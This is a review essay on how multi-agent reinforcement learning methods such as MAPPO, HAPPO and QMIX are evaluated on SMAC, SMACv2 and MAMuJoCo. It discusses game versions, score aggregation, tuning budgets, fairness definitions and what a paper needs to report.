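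The game version matters most when a paper copies scores. Yu and colleagues took scores for RODE, a method that assigns roles to agents, from earlier work and found MAPPO comparable or better on 10 of 14 maps after the same number of steps. *Imagine, Initialize, and Explore* lists the game version used for RODE as 4.6.2, so MAPPO was probably tested on an easier version than RODE.

Game version is unlikely to be the main reason that papers disagree, though. Gorsane and colleagues compared papers that had all trained for 2 million steps on four maps, and found larger discrepancies than those they linked to game version.

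### What the critic receives

MAPPO's critic needs a description of the whole battle, which SMAC provides as a global state. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, this state includes every unit's health, type and position relative to the centre of the map, as well as all agents' last actions. It is the same for every agent and omits some things that an individual agent can observe, such as its distance from each enemy and the terrain around it. An agent-specific state adds this kind of information for the agent whose value the critic is estimating.

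The choice of input can depend on convenience. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) left out Yu and colleagues' changes to the inputs because those changes were edits to SMAC itself and had made its code "unmanageably complicated". Their MAPPO therefore used the global state that the environment provides.

That version still learned to win on corridor, whereas the 2024 blog post on critic inputs reported only 3% there for the same kind of input. Something else in the code or settings must have caused the difference, so the type of critic input alone doesn't predict how well MAPPO will do.

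### From a training run to one score

Published SMAC runs last from 2 million to 40 million steps. Gorsane and colleagues recommend 2 million for methods like QMIX and 20 million for methods like MAPPO, following the ten-to-one ratio in Papoudakis and colleagues' benchmark. Only two of the 75 papers Gorsane and colleagues surveyed did this. Giving QMIX and MAPPO the same number of steps can favour QMIX, which learned faster in Ellis and colleagues' experiments. MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training in those experiments stopped at 10 million steps.

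Papers differ in how they reduce a learning curve to a single number. Some use the last few tests of each run, and others use the best test. Using the best test overstates a method's performance because it selects for lucky results. If a team's true win rate stays at 80% and an experimenter tests it 100 times, with 32 battles each time, the best test will show a win rate of about 95%.

Gorsane and colleagues propose taking the policy with the best average result during training and testing it again on 320 new battles, so that the reported score isn't inflated by the luck that helped the policy get selected. If the true win rate is 80%, chance would move the new result by about 2 percentage points in either direction, compared with 7 for a test of 32 battles.

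Comparisons can also depend on how each paper combines the scores from separate runs. If five runs end at 90, 90, 88, 85 and 0%, their median is 88% and their mean is 71%. The median describes a typical run, while the mean also reflects the failed one. *MCMARL* (2022) reports its SMAC results as means in tables and medians in plots, so comparing its tables with another paper's medians could show a gap that comes only from using different statistics.

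Return and win rate can also give different results. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its method, MRVF, had a slightly higher return than QMIX on SMACv2 but a similar win rate. It argues that return is the better measure because the agents learn to maximise it.

I think this understates the value of the win rate, because a team could collect half the maximum return without ever winning. SMAC's usual reward gives points for damage, 10 for each kill and 200 for victory. On 5m_vs_6m, where each enemy Marine has 45 health, a team that kills five of the six enemies and then loses earns at least 275 points, while a winning team earns 530. Gorsane and colleagues recommend reporting both win rate and return, which would expose such a case.

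### Observation and version settings on MAMuJoCo

MAMuJoCo also has hidden settings. One of them, agent_obsk, controls how far along the body each agent can observe. At 0, an agent observes only its own joints. At 1, it also observes the joints next to them, and each further increase of 1 extends its view by one joint.

HalfCheetah's six joints form a chain, with the two hips next to each other in the middle. In the two-agent version, each agent observes three joints when agent_obsk is 0, four when it is 1 and all six when it is 3. In the six-agent version, an agent that controls a foot observes only two joints when agent_obsk is 1 and needs agent_obsk to be 5 to observe all six.

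With the same value of agent_obsk, each agent therefore observes less of the robot when the team is larger. Kuba and colleagues found that HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents, but if agent_obsk stayed fixed, each agent also had less information in the larger teams. The setting also affects comparisons between IPPO and MAPPO. When agent_obsk is 3 on HalfCheetah 2x3, IPPO's local critic receives the positions and speeds of all the joints, so MAPPO's central critic adds little information.

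Returns also depend on the maximum episode length, usually 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end early, so doubling the limit roughly doubles the return of a robot that runs at a steady speed. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid normally end an episode when the robot falls, and they give a bonus for each step before that. Humanoid's bonus is 5 points, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps gets a return of nearly 5,000. Readers need the episode limit and some description of the behaviour to tell standing from slow walking.

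The original version of multi-agent MuJoCo used robots from OpenAI's Gym library, which OpenAI no longer maintains. The maintained version is part of Gymnasium-Robotics and uses later robot models and a newer interface to the simulator.

In the older Walker2d model, the left foot had about twice as much friction as the right, while in the latest model the two are equal. Each leg is a separate agent in Walker 2x3, so in the older version the two agents controlled legs that behaved slightly differently. This difference might have helped methods with a separate network for each agent, such as HAPPO, although the effect could be tiny. Published tests of MAPPO and HAPPO on both versions seem to be rare, so it is safer to treat returns from the two versions as results on different tasks.

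### Maps that agents can win without looking

Results on a map can't show which of two algorithms is better if both win almost every battle, even when the game version and scoring rules are identical. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best published win rates were at or near 100% on most of the 14 most popular SMAC maps. Hu and colleagues' tuned QMIX scored 100% on 12 of 15 maps and at least 90% on the other three.

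Each SMAC map starts with the same units in nearly the same places, so Ellis and colleagues suspected that agents might succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. To test this, they trained MAPPO and QMIX agents with open-loop policies, which received only the time step and the agent's identity, and compared them with ordinary agents over three runs each.

| Result for agents that see only the time step | Maps |
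|---|---|
| MAPPO as good as with normal observations | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| MAPPO worse than normal, but still wins many battles | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| MAPPO learns nothing, QMIX does well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither method learns a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z |

Open-loop agents trained with QMIX also did well on MMM2. Ellis and colleagues plot the win rates as curves rather than giving exact figures. On bane_vs_bane, MAPPO's curves run between about 80% and 100% whether or not the agents receive observations.

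These agents were not completely blind, because Ellis and colleagues kept SMAC's restriction that blocks attacks on enemies out of range. An agent could therefore learn to favour attacking and rely on the restriction to exclude impossible targets. The result still shows that agents can win on many maps with very little information about the battle.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion less strongly. Ellis and colleagues trained a new network to predict the value estimates of trained QMIX teams, with various features hidden. On corridor, the typical error was only 7.8% of the average value with every feature hidden, compared with 3.7% with none hidden. Yet open-loop agents learned nothing on corridor. Value estimates can be predictable because less reward remains as a battle goes on, so this test can't show whether agents need to observe the battle to win it.

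The open-loop results weaken many comparisons between IPPO and MAPPO. If agents can win 3s5z without observing any units, 3s5z is a weak test of whether a critic benefits from observing all of them. The map 5m_vs_6m is a better test because open-loop agents fail there and the best methods still lose about one battle in ten.

When every method wins close to 100% of its battles on a map, a small lead is very weak evidence that one method is better. A team that wins all 32 test battles could plausibly have a true win rate as low as 91%. A paper can still use such a map to compare how quickly the methods learn, but not how well they perform in the end. Including such maps in an average also shrinks real differences. If one method leads by 10 points on each of three hard maps and ties on six easy ones, its average lead is only 3.3 points.

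### SMACv2

SMACv2 was Ellis and colleagues' answer to these problems. It randomises each battle in two ways:

- **Units.** The game draws each unit from three types, with fixed probabilities. If the teams are the same size, both get the same mix of types. If the enemy team is larger, it gets extra units from the same draw.
- **Starting positions.** In some battles, the allies start at random points on one side and the enemies mirror them on the other. In the rest, the allies start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.

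SMACv2 gives each unit type its own sight and attack range. Its 15 scenarios, five for each of the game's three races, have between 5 and 20 allies. Agents train and test on the same distribution of battles, so they face new arrangements of units in testing but no new unit types.

Open-loop agents failed on every SMACv2 map. QMIX clearly outperformed MAPPO on protoss_20_vs_20 and protoss_10_vs_11, and the two performed similarly elsewhere. IPPO and MAPPO had nearly identical results, but IPPO used mostly MAPPO's settings, so the two methods weren't tuned separately. Zhong and colleagues' SMACv2 results for HAPPO and HATRPO show gaps that would not show up on SMAC's easier maps.

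Low scores on SMACv2 are harder to interpret because the highest possible win rate is unknown. *AIR* says that an algorithm can't reach 100% because the random teams are sometimes badly matched. This applies mainly to maps where the enemy has extra units, since equal-sized teams get the same unit types. On zerg_10_vs_11, a 30% win rate could mean that the agents play badly or that many battles are close to unwinnable.

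Ellis and colleagues also added a harder variant in which agents may be unable to see an enemy that a teammate has already spotted, even at close range. QMIX and MAPPO both did much worse under this restriction, so methods that handle hidden information better could improve on their results.

### Uncertainty from a few runs

To allow for differences between seeds, Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten runs and two statistical tools.

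The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For the five runs that ended at 90, 90, 88, 85 and 0%, it is about 88%, so the failed run has almost no effect. It is less noisy than the median but, like the median, hides occasional failures. The failure rate also matters to a user who can do only one training run.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a result might change with new runs. A program draws runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before, then recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated results form the interval. In the stratified version, it draws separately within each map so every map keeps its weight.

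Estimating an interval by resampling runs with replacement works poorly for a single map with three runs, which allow only ten different combinations, compared with more than 92,000 for ten runs. Combining many maps helps, but the interval still doesn't measure how the ranking would change on other maps.

Gorsane and colleagues' protocol also exaggerates small differences on maps where every method scores near the maximum. Before combining maps, it rescales the returns on each one so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which stretches even a trivial gap across the whole scale. Adding one very weak method to the comparison would shrink the gap between the others.

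Significance tests are rare in this field, and only one of the 75 papers in the survey used any. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the method with the highest average on each map against every other method. It finds that MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO are competitive on most SMAC maps, and that its own method, MACA, is significantly better than at least one of them on four of five maps. Beating at least one of three methods is a lenient criterion, because even if all the methods were equally good, three independent tests at the 5% level would have a 14% chance of at least one false positive on each map.

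### Scoring coordination

Two teams can earn the same return in different ways. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) propose measuring how agents work together as well as what they achieve. They built a test environment, STAT, in which agents choose, travel to and complete tasks at different locations. If several agents pick the same task, the closest one gets it and the others lose a turn.

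Cardei and colleagues measured the return, the number of these conflicts, the turns lost to them, the number of different tasks the agents took on, and the rate at which they finished tasks. They found policies with nearly identical returns but substantially different coordination. Penalizing conflicts changed how the agents coordinated but barely changed their task return.

They also applied the approach to foraging and warehouse games, but not to SMAC or MAMuJoCo, each of which would need different measures. On 5m_vs_6m, counting agents that choose the same target would penalise concentrated fire, which is how the Marines win. A better measure would be the number of shots wasted on an enemy that a teammate was already about to kill.

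## What counts as a fair comparison and what must be reported

Even when two methods run in the same version of an environment under the same scoring rule, the experimenter has to pick hyperparameters for each. Researchers do this in four main ways and defend all of them as fair, but which method wins can depend on which way they use.

### Four definitions of fairness

The scores below are invented. Methods X and Y each run on two tasks at three learning rates, and nothing else varies.

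| Learning rate | X, task 1 | X, task 2 | Y, task 1 | Y, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Medium | 90 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| High | 40 | 20 | 70 | 70 |

Running every method with identical settings measures the effect of swapping one update rule for another at a single setting, and it favours whichever method that setting suits. At the low learning rate X wins by an average of 70 to 60, and at the medium rate Y wins by 75 to 65. *Unreal-MAP* (2025), which introduces a platform built on the Unreal game engine, lists shared settings for MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO. HAPPO did worse than MAPPO on all four tasks, and the paper suggests that HAPPO's random update order may make training unstable. The result could also be explained by settings that suit MAPPO better.

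**Each method at its authors' settings.** Suppose X's inventors developed it on task 1 and published the medium rate. Anyone who runs it on task 2 then gets 40, against 75 for Y. This comparison measures what a user can expect from running the downloaded code, and it favours methods whose inventors worked on similar tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues used HAPPO's original settings on foraging and cooking games, although HAPPO was developed on robot and battle tasks. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) is more careful. It uses a baseline's published settings for the same task, but searches again if there are none or if they fail to reproduce the published score.

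When **each method is tuned with an equal budget** of three trials per task, X reaches 90 on both tasks and Y reaches 75. This measures how good each method gets after a given amount of searching. Increasing the budget shifts the advantage from methods that do reasonably well at many settings to methods that do very well at a few.

It is hard to say when two tuning budgets are equal. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tuned IPPO, MAPPO and a third PPO-type method, HyperMARL, over the same grid, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.004 and five seeds per configuration. IPPO and MAPPO did best at 0.0002, but HyperMARL did best at 0.0001, the lowest rate in the grid, so a lower rate might have improved its results further.

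Methods with more settings also need more trials to cover them. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gave methods with one extra setting 80 trials instead of 40. For a method with three settings, 40 trials are equivalent to a grid with about 3.4 values per setting, and matching that coverage with a fourth setting would take about 137 trials. Doubling the budget is therefore a compromise between equal trials and equal coverage.

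**One setting per method, fixed across all tasks.** X's average is highest at the low rate (70), and Y's is highest at the medium rate (75). This comparison measures how well a method performs across tasks without retuning, but the result depends on the mix of tasks. If a third task gave the same scores as task 2, X's average at the low rate would rise to 77 and X would beat Y.

The appropriate definition of a fair comparison depends on the claim. To show that updating agents in turn beats updating them together, an experimenter should tune both methods equally and give both the same kind of network. To recommend HAPPO to people who have no time to tune, the experimenter should test it with one fixed hyperparameter setting on many tasks. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies the search for a system's highest possible score as competitive machine learning, and warns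 that the maximum of a noisy quantity is hard to estimate.

### How the tuning budget can change the winner

Suppose method A scores 90 at 5% of the settings in its range and 40 at the rest, while method B scores 70 at half of its settings and 30 at the rest. An experimenter tries k settings at random and keeps the best. The chance that all k miss A's good settings is 0.95ᵏ, and for B it is 0.5ᵏ, so the expected best scores are

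A: 40 + 50 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

B: 30 + 40 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ)

| Trials, k | Expected best, A | Expected best, B | Chance that A's search finds a good setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 51.3 | 68.8 | 23% |
| 10 | 60.1 | 70.0 | 40% |
| 17 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 58% |
| 18 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 60% |
| 40 | 83.6 | 70.0 | 87% |

Averaged over many searches, B leads with up to 17 trials and A leads with 18 or more. But an experimenter usually runs only one search. With 18 trials, A's search has a 40% chance of finding nothing that scores above 40, which would leave A 30 points behind B. It takes 59 trials to bring that chance below 5%.

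Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report this whole curve instead of only the best score. The curve needs no extra training, because it can be calculated from the scores of a random search that the team has already run:

expected best of n = sum over scores v of v × (F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ)

Here F(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and G(v) is the share that scored less than v. If four trials scored 40, 40, 40 and 90, the expected best of two is 40 × 0.75² + 90 × (1 − 0.75²), or about 61.9.

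Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, objected that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. In the example, the formula allows the same trial to count twice, but an experimenter with two trials would normally try two different settings. Three of the six pairs of different trials include the 90, so the average best is 65. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, then compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. A slightly biased estimator can be more reliable if it varies less.

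The formula also assumes that the trials are independent random draws. Many recent multi-agent papers instead use a search program that picks each new setting based on earlier results. Li, Xie and Lu did this when they gave HAPPO 40 trials per task. Such a program may find good settings sooner, but the formula doesn't apply to its trials.

Rankings can change with the budget. When Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers, the simpler logistic regression performed better for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and a neural network performed better after that. Measuring the budget in trials also favored the network, which took 39 seconds to train on a graphics card, while logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor.

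Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, found similar reversals in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data. They reanalysed another team's results on Hopper, the one-legged robot. These are the expected best returns when a user can test only a few of the trained policies:

| Method | 1 policy | 3 policies | 8 policies | All policies |
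|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 (of 3) |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 (of 30) |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 (of 12) |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 (of 12) |

Behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, is best for budgets of up to four policies. CQL wins by a wide margin in the final column, but it had ten times as many settings to choose from. No one seems to have published curves of performance against budget for MAPPO and HAPPO on MAMuJoCo, so it is unknown whether their ranking also changes with the budget.

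A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be informative. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the method with the smaller budget wins, more tuning would not overturn its win. If it loses, either the method or the budget could be responsible. For example, Cardei and colleagues searched over learning rates and exploration schedules for their value-based methods but left MAPPO and IPPO at a library's settings. A win for MAPPO in that comparison would be convincing, but a loss could be due to its smaller tuning budget.

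### Searching well and testing on new seeds

To study how much hyperparameter search is enough, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, compared random search with more elaborate methods. One of these, DEHB, tries many settings in short training runs and continues only the promising ones. On three single-agent video games, DEHB with a budget of 16 runs ranked slightly ahead of a hand-tuned baseline with a budget of 810, and its margin was the same with 64 runs. Random search performed reasonably well on small budgets but gained little from larger ones.

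Their most useful finding for comparisons is that a search can select a setting that happens to do well on the seeds used for tuning. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, PPO settings that DEHB chose using one seed had an average score of 71 on that seed and 341 on new ones (lower is better). For random search, the score rose from 78 to 137. Tuning random search on three seeds reduced the gap, with scores of 88 on the tuning seeds and 99 on new ones. Adding seeds beyond three often made the results worse, and DEHB on Acrobot did not benefit from extra seeds.

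A team gives its own method an unfair advantage if it reports that method's results on the tuning seeds and a baseline's results on new seeds. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend giving every method, including the baselines, the same tuning budget and testing them all on the same set of seeds, separate from the tuning seeds. A team that reuses published settings should say where they came from and how the original team found them. If that information is missing, Eimer and colleagues prefer retuning.

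In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied tuning budgets on a much larger scale. They trained 162,864 policies with ten offline algorithms on 114 datasets, usually trying 200 settings for each pair of algorithm and dataset. On tasks with continuous actions, like those in MAMuJoCo, most of the improvement in scores came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A budget of 40 trials may therefore be enough to find a good setting for HAPPO but too small to determine whether HAPPO beats MAPPO. On tasks with discrete actions, the ranking settled after about 10 to 25 trials.

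Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the pairs. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. This suggests using most of the budget to try different settings at first, then to run more seeds for the few best ones. These results come from single agents learning from recorded data, but several agents learning at once could well be noisier.

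Omi and colleagues also offer a simple check of whether search ranges are wide enough. They calculated the share of trials with at least one value near the edge of its range, both for the top 10% of trials and for all trials. For the median algorithm, this share was only 0.1 percentage points higher among the top trials, so the ranges were probably wide enough.

### Is needing little tuning a merit?

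Some researchers argue that a method's best score matters less than how easily a user can reach it. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a number:

sensitivity = average score when tuned on each task − average score of the best single setting

In the invented table at the start of this section, X has a sensitivity of 90 − 70 = 20 and Y has 75 − 75 = 0. X is better than Y only after tuning. Real returns differ in scale between robots, so Adkins and colleagues first rescale each task, setting the 5th percentile of observed performance to 0 and the 95th to 1.

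One study measured the hyperparameter sensitivity of PPO and six variants that normalise some part of its data. It ran each algorithm 200 times at each of 625 hyperparameter settings on each of five simulated robots. All three ways of normalising the advantage raised both PPO's tuned score and its sensitivity, and in two of them sensitivity rose by more than the score. A paper that reported only tuned scores would make these variants look like plain improvements.

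Two methods can have the same sensitivity even if one has a single hyperparameter that needs careful tuning and the other has a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count the fewest hyperparameters that an experimenter must tune on each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some PPO variants, the score levelled off after three of the four hyperparameters were tuned, while for others it kept rising with each one. Both measures depend on the choice of tasks, so adding SMAC maps that every method wins with almost any hyperparameter values would make a sensitive method look robust.

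Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, go further and define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed search range for each hyperparameter, which stays the same for every dataset. Under this definition, a paper that searches different ranges on different tasks is testing several methods. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* fits the definition because it uses one search space per algorithm for all tasks.

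Jackson and colleagues draw their curves by training 20 policies at random settings, then repeatedly simulating a user who has eight of them and a limited number of test episodes to find the best. This suits offline learning, where testing a policy might mean running a real robot. In SMAC and MAMuJoCo, training takes much more compute than testing, so a curve for MAPPO should plot performance against training runs or environment steps instead of test episodes.

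Two papers from 2026 use this procedure to argue for their own methods. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method, BGP, reached a 65% success rate on a maze task with a single test episode and an arbitrary setting from its range, while three baselines tuned for the task reached 53%, 42% and 39%. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* also prints its method's default-setting scores next to its tuned scores, so readers can see how much tuning helps.

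Needing little tuning is an advantage, especially for researchers who can do only a few runs, but a narrow range can hide earlier tuning. Suppose the inventors of method A, whose good settings made up 5% of its range, discard nine-tenths of the range and keep all the good settings. Half of the remaining settings now score 90, so A's expected score after one trial rises from 42.5 to 65 and it beats B at every budget. The algorithm is the same, and the curve omits the work of finding the narrow range. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, so they instead ask researchers to report what they did.

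### What the Gorsane protocol requires

Gorsane and colleagues wrote their protocol for cooperative multi-agent learning. Its defaults are two million training steps, ten training runs, and a test of 32 episodes every 10,000 steps. Under the protocol, researchers then retest the best policy, combine the results across tasks with uncertainty intervals, and publish their raw data and code.

Gorsane and colleagues' protocol requires teams to report all hyperparameters, code-level choices, computing needs and software. Teams must also tune all baselines fairly, with the same compute budget, so a slow method such as HAPPO would get fewer trials than MAPPO. The protocol also asks for the tuning procedure, but its summary doesn't specify the number of trials, the search ranges or how to select the winning configuration, so two teams could follow it and still tune MAPPO very differently.

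SMAC agents normally train and test on the same map, so a team that also tunes settings separately for each map may end up with a method that works only on those maps. One remedy, which Gorsane and colleagues cite from older single-agent research, is to tune on one sample of environments and test on another. On SMAC, a team could choose MAPPO's settings on MMM2 and 8m_vs_9m, then test them unchanged on 5m_vs_6m. If it also reports the score after tuning on 5m_vs_6m itself, readers can see how much of the performance depends on tuning for that map. Cardei and colleagues use a compromise for their value-based methods, choosing settings on a small, a medium and a large problem and reusing them on others of similar size.

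### A minimum report

Few papers give enough detail to repeat their tuning. Dodge and colleagues found that, of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the search ranges. A useful minimum for each algorithm and task would be the chosen hyperparameter values, the search ranges, the number of trials, the selection rule, the seeds, the code, and the environment version.

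*Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026) includes a short table that lists the values tried, the number of combinations and the best combination for each method and task. Its own method was tuned over 16 combinations of two settings on each of three small grid-world tasks. The table shows that the best value of one setting was 10 on all three tasks, which was the highest value tried.

Here is the minimum report for a hypothetical comparison of MAPPO and HAPPO on HalfCheetah 2x3. The chosen values are invented.

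| Item | MAPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen actor learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| Chosen critic learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chosen ε and epochs | 0.1, 5 | 0.06, 10 |
| Range of both learning rates | 0.000005 to 0.005 | same |
| Range of ε and epochs | 0.02 to 0.3, 1 to 15 | same |
| Fixed settings | separate networks, batches of 4,000 steps, one mini-batch, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 | same |
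| Trials | 40 random settings, 3 seeds each | same |
| Selection rule | highest mean return over the last fifth of the tests | same |
| Seeds | 1 to 3 for tuning, 101 to 110 for the final result | same |
| Training length | 10 million steps per run | same |
| Code | one public repository, exact revision | same |
| Environment | exact Gymnasium-Robotics release, agent_obsk = 1, 1,000-step episodes | same |

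The range of learning rates covers the values used in both HAPPO papers. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* uses 0.001 for HAPPO on the eight-agent Ant but 0.0005 on the four-agent version, which is a reason to search again when the number of agents changes. Both methods use a separate network for each agent here, so parameter sharing can't cause a difference between them. For HATRPO, a range for δ would replace the ranges for ε and the actor's learning rate.

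The team should also publish the scores of all the trials, which requires no extra runs. Other researchers could then plot the budget curve, see how each method does at a shared setting, or check whether a nearby ε would have done just as well. The main result should come from the ten new runs.

Each method needs 40 × 3 = 120 tuning runs and 10 final runs, so the two methods need 260 runs in total. A run takes 68 minutes at the speed Zhong and colleagues measured for HAPPO on Walker 6x1, so the comparison takes about 12 days on one desktop computer. Adding shared-network versions of both methods would double this to 25 days, and repeating all four versions on six tasks would take about five months. On SMAC, where a run takes three and a half hours, 260 runs on a single map would take 38 days.

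Compute time is therefore a serious objection, particularly for small teams, but there are several ways to reduce it. The team could run all 40 settings on one seed and only the best ten on the other two. That cuts the total from 260 runs to 140, or about a week for the pair, but a good setting could be discarded after one unlucky run. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* similarly saves time by running the seeds one after another and checking after each whether to abandon the setting.

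Faster simulators help even more. Adkins and colleagues completed more than 4.3 million training runs in about 4.5 years of GPU time, or roughly 33 seconds per run of three million steps. A team could try many settings in a fast simulator and then check a few of them on MAMuJoCo, though the best settings may differ between the two.

A team that can run only ten trials per method needs 80 runs, or just under four days. If only 5% of a method's settings are good, ten trials will miss them all 60% of the time, so readers need to know that only ten were run.
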